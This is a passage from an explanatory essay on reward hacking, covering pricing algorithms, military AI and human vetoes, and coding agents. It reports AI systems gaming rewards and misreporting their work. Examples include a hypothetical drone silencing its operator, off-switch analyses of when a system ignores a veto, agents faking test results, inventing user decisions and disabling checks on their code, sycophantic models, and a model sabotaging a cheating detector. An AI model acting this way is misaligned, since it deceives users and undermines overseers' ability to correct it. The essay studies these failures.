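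The evidence is better for simpler algorithms. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two or three stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. This pattern fits weaker competition better than greater efficiency, which would also have helped stations without rivals. The researchers couldn't make one station undercut the others and watch how they responded, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was enforcing the higher prices.

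Central banks worry more about many similar agents than about one dishonest one. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms which rely on the same few models could take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. Each sale could be lawful and sensible for the firm that makes it. Suppose each of ten funds has a 1 per cent chance of selling its shares on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell on the same day is negligible, but if they all follow the same model, it is 1 per cent, or two or three days in every trading year.

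The committee also raised a possibility more like the boat in the lagoon. A trading system might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then act in ways that make stress more likely. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the firm's profits would look excellent. No one has yet observed this. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and finance ministries, likewise listed common models and shared suppliers among the main dangers. It also complained that authorities had too little data on how firms were using AI.

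Rules written for one firm at a time can't do much about this, because no single firm breaks them. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too far, and regulators can cap the size of a position or make a firm hold more capital against it. These blunter limits work whatever an agent has learned to maximise, as does Utah's short list of acne creams. A trading halt also gives people time to step in, if a few minutes is long enough for them to understand what the machines were doing.

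## The military: whether a human veto contains the danger

American commanders in Vietnam could not judge progress by the ground they held, because they often gave it up after a battle. General William Westmoreland, who led US forces there from 1964 to 1968, planned to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. After each fight, units reported how many enemy dead they had counted. This body count was a proxy for the enemy's remaining strength, and so for how close the war was to ending.

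Officers had strong reasons to report high numbers, because superiors compared units by their counts and promotions could depend on them. Checking the counts was dangerous and often impossible. Some units guessed, some counted the same bodies twice, and some counted every dead Vietnamese as an enemy soldier. In *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard reported a survey of army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Sixty-one per cent said that units often inflated the count, and only 2 per cent thought it a valid measure of progress.

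The pressure also led to deaths, since a dead farmer could raise the body count as much as a dead guerrilla. In Operation Speedy Express, which began in December 1968, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons. A confidential army review later put civilian casualties at perhaps 5,000 to 7,000.

Historians disagree about how much the body count drove decisions. Nick Turse, in *Kill Anything That Moves* (2013), treats the demand for bodies as a main cause of the killing of civilians. Gregory Daddis, in *No Sure Victory* (2011), puts more weight on the army's failure to work out what progress meant, which left it with a mass of statistics it couldn't interpret. The count certainly encouraged false confidence. In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that enemy losses had overtaken replacements in most of the country,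 and nine months later the enemy attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of progress, because Pentagon analysts had found that the enemy started most of the firefights and could limit its losses by fighting less.

People made every decision in this system, and any of them could have objected, but their superiors judged them by the same count. This matters for AI because armed forces usually answer worries about autonomous weapons by promising that a person will be able to stop them. That promise offers little protection if the AI can earn more reward by bypassing that person, or if the person has reasons not to intervene.

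### A drone that scores points for missile sites

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the best-known story about a system getting round its operator at a London conference in May 2023. According to the organisers' summary, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*, an AI-controlled drone in a simulation had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human had to approve each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

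None of this happened. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force says it never ran such a test, even in simulation. The PolitiFact fact-check *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed...* (Tuquero, 2023) rated the claim false. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence for the original account and could not trace where the thought experiment came from. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and simple arithmetic shows what would make it so.

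Suppose a drone finds 20 missile sites on a mission and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. It may fire unless it receives an order not to, and the operator forbids six of the strikes, perhaps because civilians are nearby. The table shows the drone's score if it obeys and if it silences the operator before the first refusal.

| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 100 for killing the operator |
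|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every refusal | 14 | 140 | 140 |
| Kills the operator | 20 | 200 | 100 |
| Destroys the communication tower | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Flies behind a hill that blocks the radio | 20 | 200 | 200 |

The drone loses 60 points when the operator vetoes a strike, so it scores higher if it can silence the operator and lose fewer points than that. The penalty for killing the operator removes the gain from that method but doesn't change the score for the others. Trainers could also penalise an attack on the tower, but they would then have to anticipate the drone's use of the hill. A drone that maximises this score treats the veto as an obstacle, as one would expect from Baum's argument about rules.

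If the drone may instead fire only after it receives a yes, silencing the operator scores zero. The organisers' summary suggests that the imaginary drone needed a yes, and The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own restrictions. It also asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks outright.

Requiring the operator's approval is a much better design, but it gives the drone an incentive to get more approvals. It would score 200 if it could turn the six refusals into approvals. It might learn to send the operator pictures that leave out the ambulance parked beside the launcher. This failure would be harder to notice than a destroyed tower, because the operator would still be alive and have a working veto.

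Another fix is to give the drone 10 points whenever it follows the operator's order, whether to fire or to hold. An obedient drone then earns the full 200 points and loses no points when the operator refuses a strike. But it can earn extra points by proposing strikes on barns and obeying each refusal, which would waste the operator attention that the veto depends on.

A real training run might never produce the behaviour in Hamilton's story. The drone could learn to kill its operator only if the simulator gave the operator a location that weapons could hit, and the drone attacked it at least once. Someone building a simulator to practise attacks on missile sites has little reason to include the operator's location. According to Full Fact, the BBC found defence and AI experts very sceptical of the original account. The thought experiment describes the incentive correctly, but it isn't evidence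 of how often real systems would act on it.

### Why doubt makes a system accept a veto

Hamilton's drone gains from silencing the operator because its score is fixed, so a refusal gives it no information about whether a strike is a good idea. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would change if a system were trying to serve a person whose wishes it did not fully know.

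In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can approve the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know U. A rational human approves the action only when U is positive, so waiting gives the robot the benefit of every good action and spares it the harm of every bad one. Its incentive to wait, compared with its next-best choice, is

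min { E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

The first quantity is the expected benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the expected harm it would cause by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable its off switch if the human is rational. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, it strictly prefers to wait.

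A drone example with illustrative numbers shows how this preference weakens. Say a strike is worth 10 to the people the drone serves if the target is a missile site, and −30 if it is not. The last column assumes an operator who stops every bad strike but also refuses one good strike in twenty.

| Drone's confidence that the strike is good | Value of firing at once | Value of waiting, perfect operator | Value of waiting, operator who sometimes errs |
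|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 95% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

At 80 per cent confidence, the drone has a strong reason to wait for either operator. At 99 per cent, waiting for the perfect operator is worth only 0.3 more than firing at once, and waiting for the fallible one is worth less than firing, so by its own estimate the drone does better to ignore the fallible operator's veto. If its confidence is justified, people are better off too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger is that a system could be 99 per cent confident, be wrong, and ignore the veto anyway.

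*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns about preferences from what the human communicates. When the human is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve this problem by making a system doubt everything. In the analysis by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value, and it loses more when it has more actions to choose from. A targeting system that asked its operator about every object it detected would be safe but useless, and an air force would soon replace it with a more confident one.

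The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. A drone may have seen things that its operator has not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot may then do best to bypass even a perfectly rational human. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its software. The AI system knows only which version its code suits. Code for version 1.0 is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Code for version 2.0 is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. All four combinations are equally likely.

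If the system always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average value of 1. If the system runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The system and the person share the same goal, and the person makes no mistakes, but always asking still lowers the average because the person can't see which code they are approving.

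One remedy is to tell the operator more. Garber and colleagues prove that if the system can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But giving the human only somewhat more information, or letting the system send a limited message, sometimes makes it best for the system to defer less. A drone's radio link carries only part of what its sensors record, so limited communication is the realistic case.

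Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a system might not value learning what people want and, even if it did, could not be certain of learning it correctly. A more basic limitation is that the robot in these games already cares about the human's interests. A drone trained to collect points has no uncertainty about how many points a missile site is worth. The off-switch game therefore supports building a different kind of system, but gives little reassurance about one trained on a fixed score.

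### Loopholes in fleets and dogfights

The clearest military examples of a machine exploiting the letter of the rules come from games. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which each player designs a space navy within a fixed budget. He used a program called Eurisko, which improved its designs by playing thousands of simulated battles. Most entrants brought a modest number of large, balanced warships. Eurisko's fleet won with nearly a hundred ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and packed with small weapons.

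The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a fleet's overall agility became one of the things that mattered. Damaged ships reduced it, so Eurisko sank its own damaged ships and won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournament if Lenat won a third time, and he stopped entering.

No rule forbade any of this, but few real admirals would sink their own crews to improve a fleet's average. Like the penalty for killing the drone operator, the new rules closed one loophole and exposed another. The organisers' final veto worked because nothing depended on the tournament and Lenat was willing to leave. Eurisko also had more human help than in the popular account. Lenat reviewed its results and discarded poor ideas, and he gave the program about 40 per cent of the credit for the first win.

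In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, which a small company, Heron Systems, had trained by reinforcement learning, then beat an experienced human F-16 pilot five fights to none. It often flew straight at its opponent and fired at close range, a tactic that air force training rules restrict because it risks a collision. The simulator also gave it the other aircraft's exact position, information no real pilot has.

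It is arguable whether this was a loophole or good flying. The agent won the fights it was supposed to win, and a pilot in a real war might take the same shot. But the agent had no life to lose, and a near miss didn't reduce its reward unless someone had included a penalty for it.

DARPA had encouraging results when it later moved its AI pilots to a real jet, the X-62A. In 2023 it flew them in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The AI pilots had to follow the training rules that Heron's agent had ignored. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch to disconnect the AI system, and DARPA says they never needed to use it during the dogfights. The safety pilots were unusually well placed to use a veto because they shared the aircraft with the system, had trained for the task, and gained nothing by letting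 a dangerous manoeuvre continue.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are also interested in language models, mainly as advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested them as decision-makers instead, using models that are now several generations old. Eight copies of a model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, but did not show the models the scores.

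All five models in the study escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. Nuclear attacks were a small share of all actions. But even in a scenario that began without a conflict, they made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, or 1.2 per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. An early version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training launched about 20 per game, and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

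In a partial repeat of the experiment, Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked one small model, Mistral-7B, to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and its nuclear attacks, which averaged about 0.6 per game without the instruction, stopped. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Ten runs of one model are too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved anything besides restraint.

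In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. They could lie about their intentions and often did. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

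Some scenarios ended at a deadline, and this changed the results dramatically, above all for GPT-5.2.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

*Wins leave out the games that each model played against itself.*

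GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost in games without a deadline, but it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with one. An evaluator who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it the safest of the three models.

The headline figure counts every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, and two of those actions are threats to destroy cities, which involve no explosion. It is also calculated per game, not per choice. The models made about 650 choices, and 28 of the choices before the final turn of a game were at or above this level. That makes the share of all choices at least about 4 per cent, and it would be about 11 per cent if every final choice had also reached that level.

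When a leader in the simulation chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an "accident" would replace it with a more extreme one. Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident had escalated a lesser choice. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals include these accidents without qualification. Payne's text explains them, but the results table still lists GPT-5.2 as reaching strategic war in 14 per cent of its games.

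*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on scenarios with no winner and no score. International relations experts wrote the 151 scenarios, and the researchers cast real countries as the decision-maker. They asked each model every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

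The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2 per cent for every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. These results look far milder than Payne's, but a crisis involves many decisions. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at each of 40 independent decisions would have a 55 per cent chance of choosing it at least once.

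The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. The benchmark has no human answers, so there is no way to tell from it whether experts would have been more cautious or more consistent.

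### Whether the models were chasing a score

These nuclear strikes can look like another case of the boat in the lagoon, because Payne's rules reward escalation. Each turn, territory moves towards whichever side has escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. Threats against cities gain their full value only after one side has used a nuclear weapon. The models could not see the numbers assigned to the actions, but they could see the territory change. In one losing position, GPT-5.2 described territory as "the only victory metric" shortly before ordering several tactical nuclear strikes.

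Under such rules, the lack of concessions is much less surprising than Payne finds it. A leader who concedes while the other side attacks automatically loses ground, and gains nothing in the simulation for cities that survive. Some prompts also pushed the models toward escalation. One scenario told both leaders that "Success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that launched a nuclear strike was following its instructions.

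But nobody had trained these models on a military reward, and their behaviour doesn't look like simple score-chasing. GPT-5.2 gave up games it could perhaps have won by escalating, and even in its most extreme orders it tried to avoid population centres. To explain their own results, Rivera and colleagues suggest that writing on international relations concentrates on how wars escalate, and that models may imitate what they have read. They haven't tested this, but it would help explain why models still choose nuclear threats in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, where there is nothing to win.

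Inconsistent answers are also evidence against literal pursuit of a goal, because an agent that was maximising something would usually give the same answer to the same question. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the two most escalatory models in the benchmark, yet 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from questions on which it chose a non-nuclear option in another run. That is closer to biased random choice than to deliberate strategy. A human veto may be a good remedy, because asking the model the same question twice will often expose the problem.

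A proper test for reward hacking would need two scores, as in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. The model would see only its score for territory, while the researchers would also record how many people survived. If stronger models won more territory but left fewer survivors, the analogy with the boat would hold. The published simulations don't include this comparison, so they show that language models can be dangerous military advisers, but not that reward hacking is the cause.

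### Whether the person says no

A veto needs a person with enough time, information and independence to use it, and time is shortest in air defence. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot's software had misclassified friendly aircraft as threats, and crews had little time to question it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for the US Army, later blamed uncritical trust in automation. He argued that people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and intervening when it is wrong.

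People don't always defer to machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This is a reason to train operators well, though the participants were members of the public answering a survey and did not face the pressure a missile crew does.

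Pressure to produce is the closest link to the body count, and the most disputed evidence about it comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. Officers also described constant demands for more targets. An earlier article by Abraham described another system, the Gospel, which recommended buildings to attack and let the army produce targets much faster.

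The Israeli military denies the central claims. It says it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. It also rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but they are anonymous, and no independent body has published an audit of the system.

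If the officers are right, the human veto did very little. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and checking that a target is male would catch few of them. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Lavender had learned to deceive anyone or get round its operators. The people around it wanted more targets, and a slow, careful officer would have produced fewer. Commanders could remedy that by counting the errors that checkers catch instead of the number of targets.

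### What governments have promised

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and a commander may exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. Some autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

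A decision made in advance could be safer than a rushed one at the moment of firing. A commander who restricts a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for two hours limits the harm it can do, whatever it has learned, just as Utah limited the harm from its prescribing system by restricting it to a short list of creams. In a crowded city, restrictions tight enough to limit the harm would leave the weapon with little use.

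Promises about nuclear weapons are firmer. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed this principle at a meeting in November 2024, and both governments included it in their written accounts. Even if humans control the launch, a model could still influence the intelligence assessment and the list of options that reach the president.

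"The AI arms race has a new front" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) describes talks on AI between President Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (Voice of America, November 2026) reports a stronger claim by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. It adds that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Without a text, neither government has had to define "involved" or say whether it covers an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name.

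## Low-stakes work: how lost trust limits usefulness

Most people use AI for low-stakes work, such as writing a summary, a spreadsheet formula or a small program, where a bad result wastes a day or two at worst. Reward hacking still makes AI much less useful for this work, because a faked result usually looks just like a genuine one. A program may pass its tests because it works, or because the agent copied the expected answers into it. Users who can't tell which happened have to check every result or treat every result as a little unreliable.

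In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only for average quality, so the bad cars lower the price of the good ones.

### What checking costs

Some invented costs show how quickly this reduces the value of an AI system. An honest result saves the user 30 minutes. A fake that the user doesn't notice costs 600 minutes, because they build on it for days and then have to undo the work. A check takes 12 minutes and catches every fake, after which the user does the job without AI and has lost only the 12 minutes. If *p* is the share of results that are fake, the average gain per task in minutes is

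without checking: 30 × (1 − p) − 600 × p = 30 − 630p

with checking: 30 × (1 − p) − 12 = 18 − 30p.

The two are equal when *p* is 2 per cent, and checking is worthwhile above that rate. The table applies the formulas to four cheating rates from Gray Swan's tracker.

| Share of fakes | Model with that cheating rate | Gain without checking | Gain with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 30.0 | 18.0 |
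| 0.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 25.0 | 17.8 |
| 2% | None | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| 4.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.2 | 16.8 |
| 50.9% | Grok 4.7 | −290.7 | 2.7 |
| 62.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | −365.6 | −0.8 |

So a user gains about 25 minutes a task from the first model without checking its work, and about 17 from the second and 3 from the third with checking. With the last model, even a user who checks loses time. The table is a poor basis for choosing a product, because the time figures are invented and the rates come from tests that may not match ordinary work. Gray Swan also counts some behaviour other than handing over a fake result, such as deleting a colleague's file.

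The pattern is more reliable than the figures. The user loses 12.6 minutes a task when the share of fakes rises from zero to 2 per cent, and the same again when it rises from 2 to 44 per cent. Most of the first loss comes from the risk of a single damaging fake. Once the user checks everything, each further fake wastes only the 30 minutes a genuine result would have saved.

Users decide whether to check a model's work based on how often they believe it cheats, and they may be wrong. Someone whose last model cheated may keep checking a new one that never does, and so save 18 minutes a task instead of 30, losing two-fifths of the new model's value.

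Winning that trust back takes a long time. To rule out a rate of faked results of 2 per cent or more by the usual statistical standard, the user would have to check 149 results in a row and find no fakes, which takes nearly 30 hours. A model that fakes 0.8 per cent of its results would have only a 30 per cent chance of getting through 149 tasks without one. By then, the developer might well have released another version. Few people would do this for a tool that helps with spreadsheets, so public tests are useful even when they match ordinary work poorly.

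Spot-checking a random half of the results gives a user exactly the average of the two gains in the table, so at any given rate they would do better to check everything or nothing, whichever has the larger gain. Spot checks are still useful for estimating the rate.

A faster check helps much more. If an automatic test cut the checking time from 12 minutes to 3 and still caught every fake, the gain at a rate of 4.1 per cent would rise from about 17 minutes to about 26. But if the 12-minute check missed one fake in five, the gain at 4.1 per cent would fall to about 12 minutes, and at 50.9 per cent the user would lose nearly an hour per task.

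The easiest check would be to ask the model whether it cheated. Britain's AI Security Institute tried this with five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five had cheated, and most did not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

For some jobs, checking takes as long as doing the work. The only sure way to check a summary of a long document, for example, is to read the document. If the check takes the full 30 minutes, it is never worthwhile. With the other figures unchanged, the system is then worth using only if fewer than about 4.8 per cent of its results are fake.

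### Flattery and goblins

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, praise their poor ideas and encourage their anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automatic evaluations and a small user trial had given good results. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

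A thumbs-up is a proxy for a helpful answer, but people often give one for a pleasant answer instead. Flattery can make a model's opinion almost useless. Suppose half of a writer's drafts are good, and a model praises 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. A draft it praises is then good 90 per cent of the time. If the model instead praises 95 per cent of the good drafts and 85 per cent of the bad ones, a praised draft is good only about 53 per cent of the time, and the writer has learned almost nothing. The writer can't quickly check the praise either, because a writer who could easily judge the draft wouldn't have asked.

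ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins did much less damage because anyone could see them. The case is useful mainly for showing how long a harmless, highly visible fault can last. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, when staff found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase didn't look alarming, and the company traced the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 several months later.

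The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality was higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Such mentions also grew by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the personality, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

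Developers have a harder time finding faked results, because they can't search for a particular word and users who haven't noticed the fakes won't complain.

### Agents that oversell their work

The best evidence about faked success in ordinary use is Transluce's August 2026 study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covered 8,600 sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. It counted an agent as overselling, regardless of intent, if a user who read only the agent's messages would think the work more complete or better tested than the agent's records supported. A language model judged each session by a detailed written standard, and a second model argued against every verdict of severe misconduct.

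Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of sessions. In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product and record the decisions for other agents to follow. The interview tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back empty. The agent invented an answer to each, wrote up a dozen decisions as the user's own and saved them to the project. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted, "I was effectively making up all the decisions myself".

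A milder case shows more clearly how overselling makes an agent's work less useful. An agent fixed a missing link on a website and included the fix in a list headed "Verified working". It had tested the other items, but it had never seen the page with the link, because the page was behind a login. The user could check the link in seconds. But a user who learns that "verified" sometimes means "probably fine" also has to recheck the items that the agent did test.

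The study also found severe monitor evasion, its term for an agent weakening a check on its work without permission, in 1.9 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions. When an automatic check reported errors in one agent's code, the agent added a line to the top of each file to switch the check off. Agents often described such steps as "pragmatic". Nearly half of the severe cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's unusually explicit rules about code review gave agents more rules to break.

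These rates are rough. They probably miss some of the problem, because Transluce set a high bar for severe cases and found it hard to detect agents that mislead by leaving something out. They are also rates per session, and a session can contain many separate results. The transcripts don't show how each model was trained, so nobody can tell from them how much of the overselling is reward hacking, but users have the same amount of checking to do whatever the cause.

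### What developers say, and what they produce

Programmers are well placed to notice this, because they use AI heavily and can test its output. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but only 33 per cent trusted the accuracy of the output, while 46 per cent distrusted it. The most common frustration, reported by 66 per cent, was answers that were "almost right, but not quite". In Sonar's January 2026 survey, 96 per cent of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Sonar sells software that checks code, so it has an interest in the result.

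Both surveys predate the models in the table above, and trust may have changed since. Their questions were also about accuracy in general, so the answers don't separate developers who distrust AI because it makes honest mistakes from those who have caught it faking a test.

If checking limits the value of AI, we would expect people to produce many more drafts but not many more finished products. "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

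The same gap could arise even if every programmer trusted AI completely. Besides writing code, releasing software involves deciding what to build, agreeing it with colleagues, and fitting it into the existing product. If writing code takes 36 per cent of the total time, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30 per cent. Programmers may also use AI for tidying and small repairs that never needed a release of their own. The study doesn't separate these causes from time spent checking, so it is only weak evidence about trust.

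"AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled on average, and the share later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging, since widespread faked work should have led to more reversals. But people reverse a change only when they find a fault in it, so a convincing fake can stay in place for a long time.

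Rogero expects checking code, rather than writing it, to become the main limit on coding work as agents begin to outpace the systems that verify them. If so, a developer that halved its model's cheating rate might save its customers more time than one that doubled its model's speed.

### Whether small cheats predict large ones

So far we have assumed that small cheats do little harm. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the more worrying claim that a model that cheats in small ways is also more likely to misbehave when the stakes are high. This isn't obviously true, since plenty of people who round up their expenses would never embezzle, and a model may treat a coding test as a puzzle without treating a hospital record the same way.

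*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models on examples of cheating that did only minor harm raised their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28 to 78 per cent. Training on tasks with no oversight similarly raised cheating that required the model to evade oversight, from 23 to 50 per cent. The effect was greater for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. However, the researchers wrote all the tasks to a similar pattern, so the models may have treated the serious cases as more of the same exercise.

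Anthropic's November 2025 study used more realistic training and found a wider effect. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early with the code that signals success. They then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude and that could be cheated in these ways. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time began to do other things that no reward had encouraged. When asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of runs.

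This is strong evidence that learning to cheat *can* make a model worse in general, but weaker evidence about how often that happens, because the researchers chose tasks that a model could exploit and told it how. Inoculation prompting also prevented much of the damage.

Both experiments changed a model by training it. A buyer wants to know whether a finished model's conduct on small tasks predicts its conduct on large ones, and the evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra never lied in Andon Labs' vending tests, yet it proposed sham sales when it had a revenue target and took unauthorised actions in simulated security tests. A model that cheats constantly on trivial work is probably a bad choice for important work, but a clean record on trivial work is not enough to qualify a model.

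### How one cheat spreads to other agents

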